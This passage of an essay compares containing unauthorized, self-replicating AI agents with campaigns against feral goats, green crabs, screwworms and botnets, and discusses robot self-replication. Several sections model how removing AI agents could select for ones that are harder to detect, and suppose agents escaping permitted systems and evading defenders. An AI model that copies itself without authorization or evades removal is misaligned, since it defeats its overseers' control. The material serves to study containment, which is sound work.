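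In this model, a defender can do better by removing fewer agents if they all come from one lineage. Suppose each lineage has 2,000 agents. Cutting both to 1,000 leaves 2,000 agents, and the population grows again. Cutting one lineage to 100 and leaving the other alone leaves 2,100, but both lineages die out because the larger one has lost most of its partners. An early decline doesn't prove that containment has worked, because a population with 1,000 agents in one lineage and 250 in the other shrinks for seven generations and then grows without limit.

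Cadotte's other counterexample concerns defenses that change over time. For example, some agents might run on rented servers and others on office computers, with each agent lasting one generation. Under the first rule, each office agent leaves two successors on rented servers, and server agents leave none. Under the second rule, each server agent leaves two successors on office computers, and office agents leave none.

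Either rule eliminates the population within two generations if it stays in force. Under the first rule, 100 office agents leave 200 server agents, which leave no successors if the rule doesn't change. But if the operator then switches to the second rule, the 200 server agents leave 400 office agents. Switching rules every generation keeps doubling the population because each new generation is under the rule that lets it reproduce.

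This growth depends heavily on timing. When Cadotte applied the two rules in random order, the population died out in all 20 trials. In a less extreme version, agents leave an average of 0.1 successors of a given type wherever the simple rules gave them none. Either rule alone still makes the population die out, and strict alternation still doubles it, but only four of 20 random schedules ended with more agents than they started with. Keeping each rule in force for at least two generations guarantees eventual decline in that version. The example gives operators who rotate defenses a reason to test the whole schedule, but it doesn't show that rotation usually backfires.

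### How removal can leave harder targets

Suppose 990 unauthorized agents are easy to find, ten are hard to find, and successors inherit this difference. Under routine removal, an easy-to-find agent leaves 0.8 successors on average and a hard-to-find agent leaves 1.2.

| Generation | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 260 | 30 | 289 |
| 12 | 68 | 89 | 157 |
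| 18 | 18 | 266 | 284 |
| 26 | 3 | 1,145 | 1,148 |

For 12 generations the defender sees steady progress as the total falls by 84%. The total then rises past its starting level, and by then almost every agent is of the type the defender is bad at finding. No agent has to plan this or even know that anyone is removing agents. Antibiotics can have the same effect when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections. Chemotherapy can shrink a tumor while drug-tolerant cells survive and cause a relapse.

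Other controls create similar pressures. Cadotte notes that limits on resources can favor agents that get them another way, and that rules on who may launch new agents can favor agents that launch them outside the permitted channels.

A defense can do more harm than good if the surviving agents take over the launches of those it removes. In one of Cadotte's examples, a permitted population has nine ordinary agents and one risky agent. Each launch by an ordinary agent has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorized successor, compared with 51% for the risky one. A defense halves the number of ordinary agents every generation but misses the risky one. If each agent gets one launch per generation, the defense reduces the expected number of unauthorized successors over eight generations from 4.8 to about 4.3. If the operator still makes ten launches every generation and divides them among the remaining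 agents, the expected number rises to about 22.

None of this applies if the units leave no successors. If a defender shoots down the most visible drones and an automated plant builds the next batch to the same design, the surviving drones pass nothing on. The new drones become harder to find only if the plant or its designers change the design in response to the losses. When agents escape from a permitted system, selection can act on the lineages they start outside it, while new escapees keep bringing in the traits of the permitted population.

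### Has anyone observed selection among AI agents?

Selection requires that units differ, that their successors inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many successors each unit leaves. An AI agent that copies its weights exactly seems to fail the first condition. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that such a system replicates but can't evolve. Cadotte's reply to this kind of argument is that successors can also inherit code, instructions and working notes, all of which can change without retraining.

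An experiment supports Cadotte on this point. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany each task. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt.

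In one market, wrong answers cost money, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, agents paid for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though wrong answers cost nothing. Agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably, so selecting for short answers also made arithmetic worse. Removing agents could have similar side effects. If it selects for agents that are hard to detect, it might also change traits that defenders weren't monitoring.

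The agents received no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not have adjusted their behavior deliberately. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which the program removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting alone tends to improve the prompts. Compared with the control, final accuracy was significantly higher in the first market and significantly lower in the second. These results are good evidence that selection can act on AI agents with identical weights. However, the experimenters' program, not the agents, did all the removing, copying and rewriting.

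In Hintze's experiments, the language models took a larger part in their own reproduction. Each model wrote a text that was both the program for training its offspring and the training data, and errors in the text acted as mutations. Surrounding software ran the program and gave each model a fixed computing budget. In a population of 100, the average share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations, mainly because two mutations that improved training spread.

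These models had only about 27,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and could do little except reproduce. When Hintze tried a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model with 600 million parameters, training one child took about two days on a rented data-center chip. On standard tests, the child beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze concludes that large models are not currently heading toward this kind of reproduction.

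Hintze also found that evolution can lead a population to stop mutating. In another experiment, tiny models copied their weights with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out as harmful changes built up, but 12 disabled the instruction that made the changes and copied themselves exactly from then on. Exact copying protected them from harmful mutations but ended their ability to adapt. A population of AI agents that copied everything exactly, including its instructions and notes, would likewise stop producing new ways to evade removal.

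Cadotte judges that present AI systems generally have only some of the features that evolution without human direction requires. The closest case Cadotte discusses is *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), in which two Anthropic researchers ran simplified replication tests in a contained setting. Successors inherited and revised their parents' working notes, and performance improved over generations. But notes can improve because each successor adds what it has learned, even if every agent leaves the same number of successors. To show selection, researchers would need to record what each agent inherited and how many successors it left. An operator removing unauthorized agents could look for the same pattern by checking whether the descendants of agents that survived one sweep are more likely than others to survive the next.

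## What happened when people tried to remove reproducing pests and computer worms?

Removal alone has eliminated large animal populations, mostly on islands. On Santiago Island in the Galápagos, hunters removed all the feral goats, more than 79,000, in under four and a half years without reducing their food supply. They succeeded because they killed goats faster than the survivors could breed and no new goats could reach the island.

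*Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats* (Cruz, Carrion and colleagues, 2009) puts the cost of clearing an island of goats at about $6.1 million, including $2.0 million for the last 1,000. Those goats were hard to find and cost about $2,000 each to remove, compared with roughly $50 for each of the others. Stopping at 99% would have left about 790 goats to repopulate the island. When goats became scarce, the hunters released some with radio collars, known as Judas goats, which joined the remaining herds and revealed their location. The campaign spent nearly $500,000 more on checking that no goats were left.

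### Removal that helped the young survive

Seadrift Lagoon in central California also looked like a good place for removal, because it is only about two kilometers long and a tide gate limits its connection to the sea. In 2009 it held about 125,000 European green crabs, an invasive species that damages shellfisheries. Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues tried to trap them all (*Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate*, 2021). Fewer than 10,000 crabs were left by 2013, but by August 2014 there were about 300,000.

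Adult green crabs eat young ones. The mesh of the traps let small crabs escape, so trapping removed mostly adults, and with few adults left, far more of the young survived. In the curve Grosholz and colleagues fitted to their trapping records, a catch with 5,000 fewer adults was followed by about twice as many juveniles the next year.

The researchers tested this explanation in 81 tank trials, each of which put one larger crab with five juveniles for two days. A larger crab had about a 50% chance of eating a juvenile if it was 4.75 times as wide, and a 90% chance if it was 8.25 times as wide, while crabs of similar size rarely ate each other. Four nearby bays where nobody was removing crabs had no surge in 2014, so weather or ocean currents probably didn't cause the one in the lagoon. The lagoon's crabs also differed genetically from those at five other sites along the coast, so the new crabs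 probably hadn't drifted in from elsewhere. More breeding per female doesn't explain the surge either, because the share of females carrying eggs was high in 2013 but had been nearly as high in 2011, and no surge followed then.

The growth condition N(1 + g − m) treats the gain per unit, g, as fixed. At Seadrift, g rose as the number of adults fell. The epidemic model of computer viruses has a weaker version of this effect, because each cleaned computer can be infected again. But in that model, faster cleaning always lowers the number of infected computers, whereas five years of trapping at Seadrift more than doubled the number of crabs.

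The surge lasted only a year, because the young crabs grew up and began eating the next generation. The team kept trapping, and from 2015 to 2018 the population stayed between 30,000 and 50,000, well below its original size. Ecologists use the term *hydra effect* for a rise in a population's average size caused by more of its members dying, whereas Seadrift had a one-year surge followed by a lasting reduction. Removal failed to eliminate the crabs but did contain them.

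In UC Davis' *When 'Eradicated' Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*, Grosholz similarly argued for "functional eradication", meaning keeping a species scarce enough to limit the damage it does. Even that takes a lot of trapping. *An integrated integral projection model*, a statistical study of green crab removal, estimates that 2,800 shrimp traps set all year would still leave a quarter as many crabs as no trapping, though all would be under 60 millimeters wide. Light trapping would barely change the population. *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean*, a review of trapping programs, describes successes like the one at Lummi Sea Pond as exceptions and notes that crabs often rebound even after intense trapping.

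### Releasing sterile flies

The campaign against the New World screwworm targeted the insect's reproduction instead. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. A female can lay up to 450 eggs every three or four days, and a generation can take as little as 20 days. But females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. From the 1950s, US scientists bred screwworms in factories, sterilized them with radiation and released them in huge numbers.

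A simple model shows why this can work better than killing flies. Suppose a wild population would grow fivefold in each generation, and sterile flies compete for mates as well as wild ones do. With N wild flies and S sterile ones, a fraction N/(N + S) of wild females mate with fertile males, so the next generation has

5N × N/(N + S)

wild flies. The table compares a campaign that kills 90% of the flies in every generation before they breed with one that releases nine million sterile flies per generation.

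| Generation | Wild flies, killing 90% | Wild flies, releasing 9 million sterile flies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 131,579 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 9,480 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 50 |
| 5 | 31,250 | Fewer than 1 |

Both campaigns start by cutting R from 5 to 0.5. Killing 90% of the flies each generation keeps R at 0.5, but in practice this gets harder as the flies become scarce, as it did with the goats. Releasing nine million sterile flies each generation keeps lowering R, because they compete with fewer wild males as the population shrinks. By generation 3, there are about 950 sterile flies for every wild one.

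In this model, the wild population shrinks only if N is below a threshold of S/4, or 2.25 million flies. If the factory could supply only three million sterile flies, the threshold would be 750,000, and the original population of one million would keep growing. A program that releases too few sterile flies can therefore fail against a population that a larger program would wipe out.

*An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012) describes early attempts to eliminate the screwworm, a fly, by releasing sterile flies. On Sanibel Island, four kilometers off Florida, every egg mass that researchers collected was sterile after eight weeks of releases in the early 1950s. But fertile flies kept arriving from the mainland, so the population never disappeared. On the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954, sterile flies eliminated the screwworm within 14 weeks.

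The fly returned to Curaçao in 1975, probably with imported livestock, and researchers used the outbreak to test killing adults before releasing sterile flies. From February to May 1977 they distributed poisoned bait across the island. The number of adults in survey traps fell by 65–85%, and reported infestations in animals fell by 30–70%. The researchers then switched to sterile flies, which eliminated the remaining population in three to four weeks. The trial shows that killing and sterile releases can work well together, since every wild fly killed raises the ratio of sterile flies to wild ones. It can't show whether more poison would have eliminated the population, because the researchers stopped using it.

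On the mainland, the campaign cleared screwworm from the southeastern United States by 1959, and officials declared the whole country free of it in 1966, but flies kept arriving from Mexico. In 1972 the southwestern states had 95,600 cases, even though the campaign had released an average of about 135 million sterile flies a week during the previous year's buildup. The last case from a locally established population was in 1982.

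Researchers disagree about how much the sterile flies contributed to the screwworm's decline. An earlier critic, Readshaw, attributed the decline to cold weather and called the eradication a "grand delusion". Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, also found that weather mattered a great deal. In their regression, the previous year's temperature and monsoon rainfall predicted the number of cases, but the number of sterile flies released did not. They estimate very roughly that the releases were only 1.7% as effective as ideal ones would have been, but the factories made up for this by producing very large numbers of flies.

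But weather can't explain why the fly stayed away. The same regression predicts large outbreaks in several years after 1982, including 1991, 2007 and 2010, but none occurred. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that a run of cold years from 1976 to 1980 reduced the fly population in Texas and northern Mexico, and that massive releases of sterile flies then reduced it so much that the remaining flies couldn't find fertile mates. In Mexico's tropical south, where cold had little effect, they attribute eradication to the sterile flies.

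Killing larvae with insecticide also favored flies that could survive it, a side effect that sterile releases avoid. Mastrangelo and Welch cite a Jamaican strain with 78-fold resistance to one common chemical.

### The screwworm's return

The campaign never eliminated screwworm flies from South America, so it needed a barrier of sterile flies to keep them there. A shorter barrier took fewer sterile flies to maintain. The barrier at the US–Mexico border had to span about 2,400 kilometers, compared with 190 kilometers at the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico. Planners expected a barrier at Tehuantepec to need 150 million sterile flies a week, compared with 40 million for one in eastern Panama. The campaign therefore moved south country by country. Mexico was free of screwworm by 1991 and Panama by 2006. Aircraft then kept releasing sterile flies near the Colombian border every week.

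This arrangement depended on continuous production of sterile flies. The program closed its large Mexican factory in 2012, mainly to save money, leaving the Panama factory as the only source. In July 2023, Panama declared an emergency after a surge in livestock infestations. *Of cattle and humans*, a review of the fly's return, traces its spread through Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala over the following year and into southern Mexico by early 2025. By late October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people, according to the CDC's summary *New World Screwworm Outbreak*.

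The first US animal case of the New World screwworm outbreak came on June 3, 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reported 116 confirmed animal cases by early November, nearly 55% more than a week earlier. At the end of November the fly was still spreading, and a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

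In June, Birenbaum (2026), in *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*, had already found agreement in both parties that the country was producing far too few sterile flies. In August, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, APHIS, put the Panama factory's output at about 100 million flies a week. A converted plant in Mexico was working up to another 100 million, and a Texas plant designed for 300 million was still under construction. APHIS notes that production was about 500 million a week during the eradication of the 1960s and 1970s.

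The sterile insect method continued to suppress screwworms wherever there were enough sterile flies, but more screwworms could always arrive from South America. This is a large-scale case of arrivals from outside, in which a defender who has cleared an area must keep paying for the barrier. Even so, the campaign kept the United States largely free of the fly for more than 40 years, and Mastrangelo and Welch put the benefit to livestock producers across the region at over a billion dollars a year.

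### What botnet takedowns left behind

People who fight botnets can make a host immune, which the goat hunters couldn't do. The botnet Mirai, which appeared in 2016, shows how much this matters. It infected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis and colleagues found that it took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and reached a peak of about 600,000.

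Like Code Red, Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the US government's computer emergency team warned in October 2016 that Mirai could quickly reinfect a device if its owner reconnected it before changing the password.

Arresting its creators did not end Mirai either, because the arrests could not recall the code or fix the infected devices. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, but one of them had posted the source code on a criminal forum in the fall of 2016. The Justice Department said at the time of the pleas that other criminals had since used variants of the code in new attacks.

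Defenders against the Conficker worm tried to cut its operators off from the infected machines rather than remove the worm from them. Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Each copy calculated a new list of internet domain names every day and checked them for instructions. Defenders extracted the calculation from the worm's code, worked out the lists in advance, and registered or blocked the names before the operators could use them. The early versions produced 250 names a day. When a new version raised this to 50,000 in April 2009, a coalition of companies and domain registries blocked those too.

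The operators still updated some machines through direct connections between infected computers, but they eventually abandoned the botnet. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found nearly a million computers still infected six years after defenders took over the domains, down from several million. National programs to help people clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate of decline. The infection seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers that ran Windows XP.

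The effort against Conficker failed to eliminate the worm, but it largely stopped criminals from using millions of infected computers in attacks, even while most copies of the worm were still running. The computers that remained infected still posed a risk because they were open to other malware, and Asghari and colleagues found that some were also infected with GameOver Zeus.

The 2021 operation against Emotet took over its control system and removed the malware from infected computers. Emotet spread through malicious email attachments, and its operators sold access to the computers it infected. The US Justice Department counted 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In late January, police in several countries seized control of its servers, which numbered in the hundreds, according to the European police agency Europol. They used Emotet's update system to send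 infected computers a replacement file that cut them off from its operators, and the file uninstalled the malware in April. As with the emergency packet that stopped the Xerox worm, defenders could reach many units at once because they all received commands through the same channel.

Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the seizure, when a separate botnet called TrickBot began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. By March 2022, the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers. That count covers a much shorter period than the Justice Department's, so comparing the two doesn't show how far Emotet had recovered. Removing nearly every copy stopped Emotet for less than a year, because the takedown had left people with the code, a motive and another way into victims' computers.

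Some devices carry malware before anyone buys them. BADBOX is a family of malware found mainly on cheap Android devices, such as TV boxes. In December 2024, Germany's federal cybersecurity office cut the connection between up to 30,000 of these devices and the criminals' servers. In June 2025, the FBI warned about a successor, BADBOX 2.0, which appeared after the original campaign was disrupted. Criminals installed it before the devices were sold or through malicious apps that the devices required during setup. The next month, Google sued the alleged operators in a New York federal court and said more than ten million devices were compromised.

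BADBOX is more like the drone factory than like a worm, because infected devices don't make the new ones. Cutting off 30,000 devices in Germany therefore does not reduce the number that reach shops the next month. To reduce production, defenders have to deal with manufacturers, software suppliers and shops.

### How fast does a response have to be?

Defenders against a computer worm may have only minutes to respond, rather than the years the goat hunters had. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly a response would need to begin. Their main example, based on the Code Red worm, had 360,000 vulnerable computers, and each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second.

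Researchers compared two defenses against a computer worm. With address blacklisting, defenders have to detect each infected computer separately and block its traffic. With content filtering, they identify the worm's traffic by its content and block it, whichever computer sends it. To keep infections below 1% of vulnerable computers over a day, defenders using blacklisting had to block each infected machine within about 20 minutes. Those using content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began.

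The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, R. A random attempt at one of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses had about a one in 12,000 chance of reaching a vulnerable computer. At ten attempts a second, an infected machine would find one roughly every 20 minutes. If defenders block the machine sooner than that, R is below 1. A worm that made 1,000 attempts a second would leave them 12 seconds.

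Content filtering is limited instead by how fast the worm spreads. The simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes at first, so a single infection takes around 2.7 hours to become 3,600, which is 1% of the vulnerable computers. The filter must be in place with some time to spare, since a worm may by chance spread faster at the start. Filtering can start later than blacklisting because one filter works against every copy of the worm.

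These limits apply to a nearly perfect defense, in which every network takes part. Moore and colleagues found that containment also depended on covering nearly all routes between vulnerable computers, because a fast worm could spread through the gaps. They concluded that the defense would have to be automatic because people could not respond quickly enough.

### Worms do not plan, and animals cannot be patched

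Several of these problems carry over to AI agents. Published model weights would still be available after defenders removed the agents, as Mirai's source code was after the arrests. An unprotected computer or a stolen account that still works could let a new agent in after defenders have removed the old one. If agents keep arriving from elsewhere, a defender who clears one company's servers may face the same problem as the researchers on Sanibel Island.

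The surge at Seadrift happened because adults were killing most of the young, so it is less likely to have a close parallel among AI agents. If agents compete for the same computers or accounts, removing some would leave more for the rest, but that usually lets a population recover quickly to its old level rather than grow to twice that size. Sterile releases also have no obvious parallel, since an agent doesn't need a mate to copy itself.

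Human operators did much of the work of keeping these botnets going. People chose to rebuild Emotet and to turn Mirai's code into new botnets, so those recoveries don't meet the definition of a self-replenishing population. They show what a determined group can do with surviving code, but not whether AI agents could do the same without such a group. The agents would have to find new computers, regain access and change their methods themselves.

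Copies of Conficker could do little without instructions, and they looked for them in places that defenders could calculate in advance. An AI agent that chose its own actions could keep doing harm after losing contact with its operator. It might also pick a new meeting place that no one could predict by reading its code. Researchers have already tested worms that use language models to choose how to attack. Conficker and the other worms in this section followed fixed procedures, so the defenses that worked against them may be easier for a planning agent to get around.

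Defenders against AI agents also have advantages that pest controllers lack. Hunters can't make an island uninhabitable for goats without harming everything else living there, but a software company can fix a flaw once and protect every computer that installs the update. The owner of a stolen account can also cancel its access key. These measures only work if people carry them out, and the Conficker worm infected millions of computers after a patch for the flaw it exploited was available.

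Hardware requirements may be the larger advantage for containment. Mirai could run on a cheap camera, and a screwworm needs only a wound. An agent that runs its own copy of a large AI model needs a powerful computer, so there are far fewer places where it can run.

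## Could a population of robots replace its own losses?

Robots could replace their own losses only if machines did all the work of making a robot, from mining ore to final assembly, or if the robots had a large stock of finished parts. An AI agent can copy itself onto an existing computer, but a new robot needs its own motors, battery, sensors and processor, each of which takes materials, energy, tools and several stages of assembly to make. No group of robots does all of this work today.

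### How much of itself can a factory make?

*Closure* is the share of its own parts and processes that a manufacturing system can supply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) surveys the self-replicating machines proposed or built by then and treats closure as the basic problem in designing one. A fully closed system has to make all its own materials and parts, generate the energy it uses and control every step. To replace its losses, it also has to copy itself before it wears out. If a set of machines takes ten years to build a copy of itself but wears out after eight, it leaves 0.8 successors on average, so the population shrinks even though it can make every part.

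Suppose a robot factory makes 95% of each robot by weight and imports the rest, including the processor chips. It supports 1,000 robots, loses 10% of them each month, and has enough imported parts in stock to build another 1,000. The factory can replace every loss for ten months. After that, the population shrinks by 10% a month and halves in about six and a half months. If the factory can recover the imported parts from half of the lost robots, the stock lasts 20 months instead.

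Raising closure from 95% to 99% might not let the factory run any longer once imports stop. If it starts making its own motors but still imports every chip, the weight of its imports may fall by 80%, but the chips run out on the same day as before.

Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90–96% closure was possible for certain products. At 96%, a space program would have to launch only 4% of the material, which would save a lot of money. Someone trying to contain the machines would care more about what that 4% consisted of and who could supply it.

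Freitas and Merkle call these imports "vitamin parts", because humans can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from their food. Microchips are the main example, since making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A factory could add that equipment, but it would then have to make the equipment's parts and the machines that make those parts.

Freitas and Merkle know of no fundamental obstacle to 100% closure. They point out that all the factories in the United States can together make more factories. But that example is a whole national economy run by people, and a small group of robots that escaped from a warehouse would have nothing comparable.

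### NASA's self-copying lunar factory

At a NASA workshop in 1979, a working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tons of machinery from Earth. Machines that made only solar cells would take 6,000 years, at about 167 tons a year, while machines that first made more machines would take less than 20 years. For example, if the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 8,192 after 13 years, and they could make all the cells in about nine months.

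NASA followed this up with a summer study in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the proposed 100-ton "seed" factory, which would use lunar materials to expand until it could make useful products and copies of itself.

The team planned to work up to this in three stages. First, a computer-controlled arm would assemble a second arm and computer from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit cards and limb sections. Later systems would assemble those pieces from chips, motors and gears, and eventually build the machines that make the parts. Freitas and Merkle report that NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the work.

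Freitas and Gilbreath also explain why claims of self-replication can mislead. "Reproduction" would be very simple for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Judging such a claim requires knowing how much of the work others did before the robot started.

A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with partial closure. People would land as little as 12 tons of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years, controlling it remotely at first, as it became able to supply more of its own needs. The result would be 156 tons of equipment with 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tons with 100,000 robots under more favorable assumptions. Until closure was complete, people could stop the growth by ending the deliveries.

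### Grey goo

The best-known worry about self-replicating machines concerns microscopic ones. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. Drexler warned that tough, fast replicators could spread beyond control and consume living things, a scenario that became known as *grey goo*.

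Closure could in theory be easier at the molecular scale. A chip factory weighs tens of thousands of times as much as the chips inside it, whereas one of Drexler's proposed molecular arms would have only about 50 parts. Freitas and Merkle calculate that such an arm could assemble its own mass in about four seconds. But a replicator operating in the wild would still have to find energy and the right chemical elements wherever it went.

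Robert Freitas examined these limits in 2000 in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. "Ecophagy" means consuming the living environment. Turning living matter into machines would give off a lot of heat. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. The heat would not bring the reproduction number below 1, but it would give defenders a warning and some time to act. That helps only if somebody is watching for the heat and has a response ready.

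In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing could provide its economic benefits without free-living replicators. A desktop factory could contain many tiny fabricators fixed in place, and its owner would supply the power and prepared chemicals. Such a factory could make another factory, but its parts could not move around or live off natural materials.

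Grey goo seems unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine designed for the factory would lack most of what it needed to survive outside. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but thought it would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to do it. They proposed banning such machines and considered weapons a more serious problem, since weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment. Nobody has built the machines that the warning and the replies describe.

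### Robots that build robots from spare parts

Larger robots have begun to assemble and repair themselves, but only from ready-made modules. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built bar-shaped modules that can change length and join at their ends with magnets. Six modules formed a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh and used it as a walking stick, making it two thirds faster downhill. In another test, a robot shed a dead module and replaced it with one it found. An operator controlled the modules throughout, and the change from a flat shape to a tetrahedron required a ledge and an obstacle in the right places.

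Members of the same laboratory at Columbia University later used one robot to produce a whole second robot. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a robot made of five modules and scattered five more on the floor. The robot docked with each in turn, the new modules folded into the same shape as the original, and the two robots separated. The new robot could move on its own. The process also worked with a three-module design.

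A person steered the robot to every module. Each design succeeded once, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the new robot can make a third. Each module already contained a battery, motors and a small computer, so the robot did only the last, simple step of building the new one.

Salvaging parts from destroyed robots could make a robot population harder to wear down. If each robot had five modules and four still worked after it was destroyed, the survivors could build four new robots from every five lost. A defender would then have to destroy the modules or carry them away to reduce the population much.

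Robots also do some of the work in robot factories. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. UBTech's own humanoids stack pallets, load goods and carry materials there alongside human staff, while the assembly area uses robotic arms, manipulators and rotating workbenches. The plant's capacity is well above UBTech's recent sales, which were 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

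Loading and carrying are fairly predictable jobs. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives said humanoid robots still struggled when a task required intuition or departing from a programmed routine. Repairing a broken production line often requires both.

### How fast could automated industry grow?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace will last, because growth started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The scarcest components at present are reducers, not chips. Reducers are precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000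 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

Those estimates assume that people run the factories. *The industrial explosion* considers what would happen if robots did the physical work and AI systems did the thinking. The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently, and the essay tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots would take about a year to double for the first time.

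Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. If robots could staff them, the economy could put its output into more machines, power plants and robots. Binder calculates that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. The calculation assumes AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, including operating machinery. The whole economy's first doubling would still take several years, because there would be very few robots at the start.

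If some machines in such an economy were turned against people, destroying machines at random would be a slow way to defeat them, because an economy that doubles every year shrinks only if it loses more than half its machines each year. But it would grow far more slowly than the Slammer worm, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, and its mines and power stations cannot be hidden.

Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers could move to that task from all the others, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The need for people is a minor obstacle to growth, but it could be decisive for containment, because the people doing that task could stop production by refusing to do it.

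### What the drone war shows about factories

Russia's attack drones are a current example of machines replaced by a separate source. People order the replacements, so the drones are not a self-replenishing population, but figures for both production and losses have been published.

Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month in October 2026, including decoys and reconnaissance drones, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. About 4,000 were jet-powered and 2,000 were Geran-2s, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed. Russia also held about 6,200 Gerans of all types in reserve. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that Russia launched 6,421 drones at Ukraine in November and that Ukraine shot down 5,284 of them, or 82%. Russia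 was therefore using attack drones about as fast as it made them, and had about a month's supply in reserve.

An attack drone flies one way, so Russia loses it whether or not Ukraine shoots it down. Better air defense saves lives and power stations but doesn't reduce Russia's stock. If Ukraine had shot down 90% of November's drones, the number it missed would have fallen from 1,137 to about 640, and Russia would have had the same number left for December.

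Losses influenced the design of the next drones. Slow propeller-driven drones had become easy targets for Ukrainian machine-gun teams, so in the summer of 2026 Russia moved production toward jets. Owl Insight's figures imply that in November Ukraine shot down 73% of the jets and 89% of the other drones. Russian planners chose to build more of the type that survived more often, and selection has the same effect in a population that reproduces.

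Ukraine has also attacked the factories that make the drones. In April 2025 it sent six long-range drones at Alabuga, the main Shahed production site, but Faragasso (2025), in *Alabuga Special Economic Zone Post-Attack Analysis and Air Defense Site Identification*, judged that the attack failed and that Russia probably shot down nearly all of them before they arrived. Ukraine did destroy a plant at Taganrog, but bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* describes Russia's drone industry as still expanding. The plant made Orion drones, so its loss would not have reduced the supply of Shaheds.

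Russian drone launches fell by about 35% in August 2025. Khomenko, in *Russia's Drone War Falters as Ukraine Strikes Shahed Factories and Supply Lines*, attributes the drop to strikes on factories and warehouses. By October, launches had recovered more than half of that drop, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*. They fell again in June 2026, after Ukrainian missiles hit an electronics plant in Cheboksary, and the newsletter Trench Art attributed the decline to strikes of this kind.

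| Month | Drones launched at Ukraine | Count from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 1,900 | CSIS |
| July 2025 | Over 6,300 | Khomenko |
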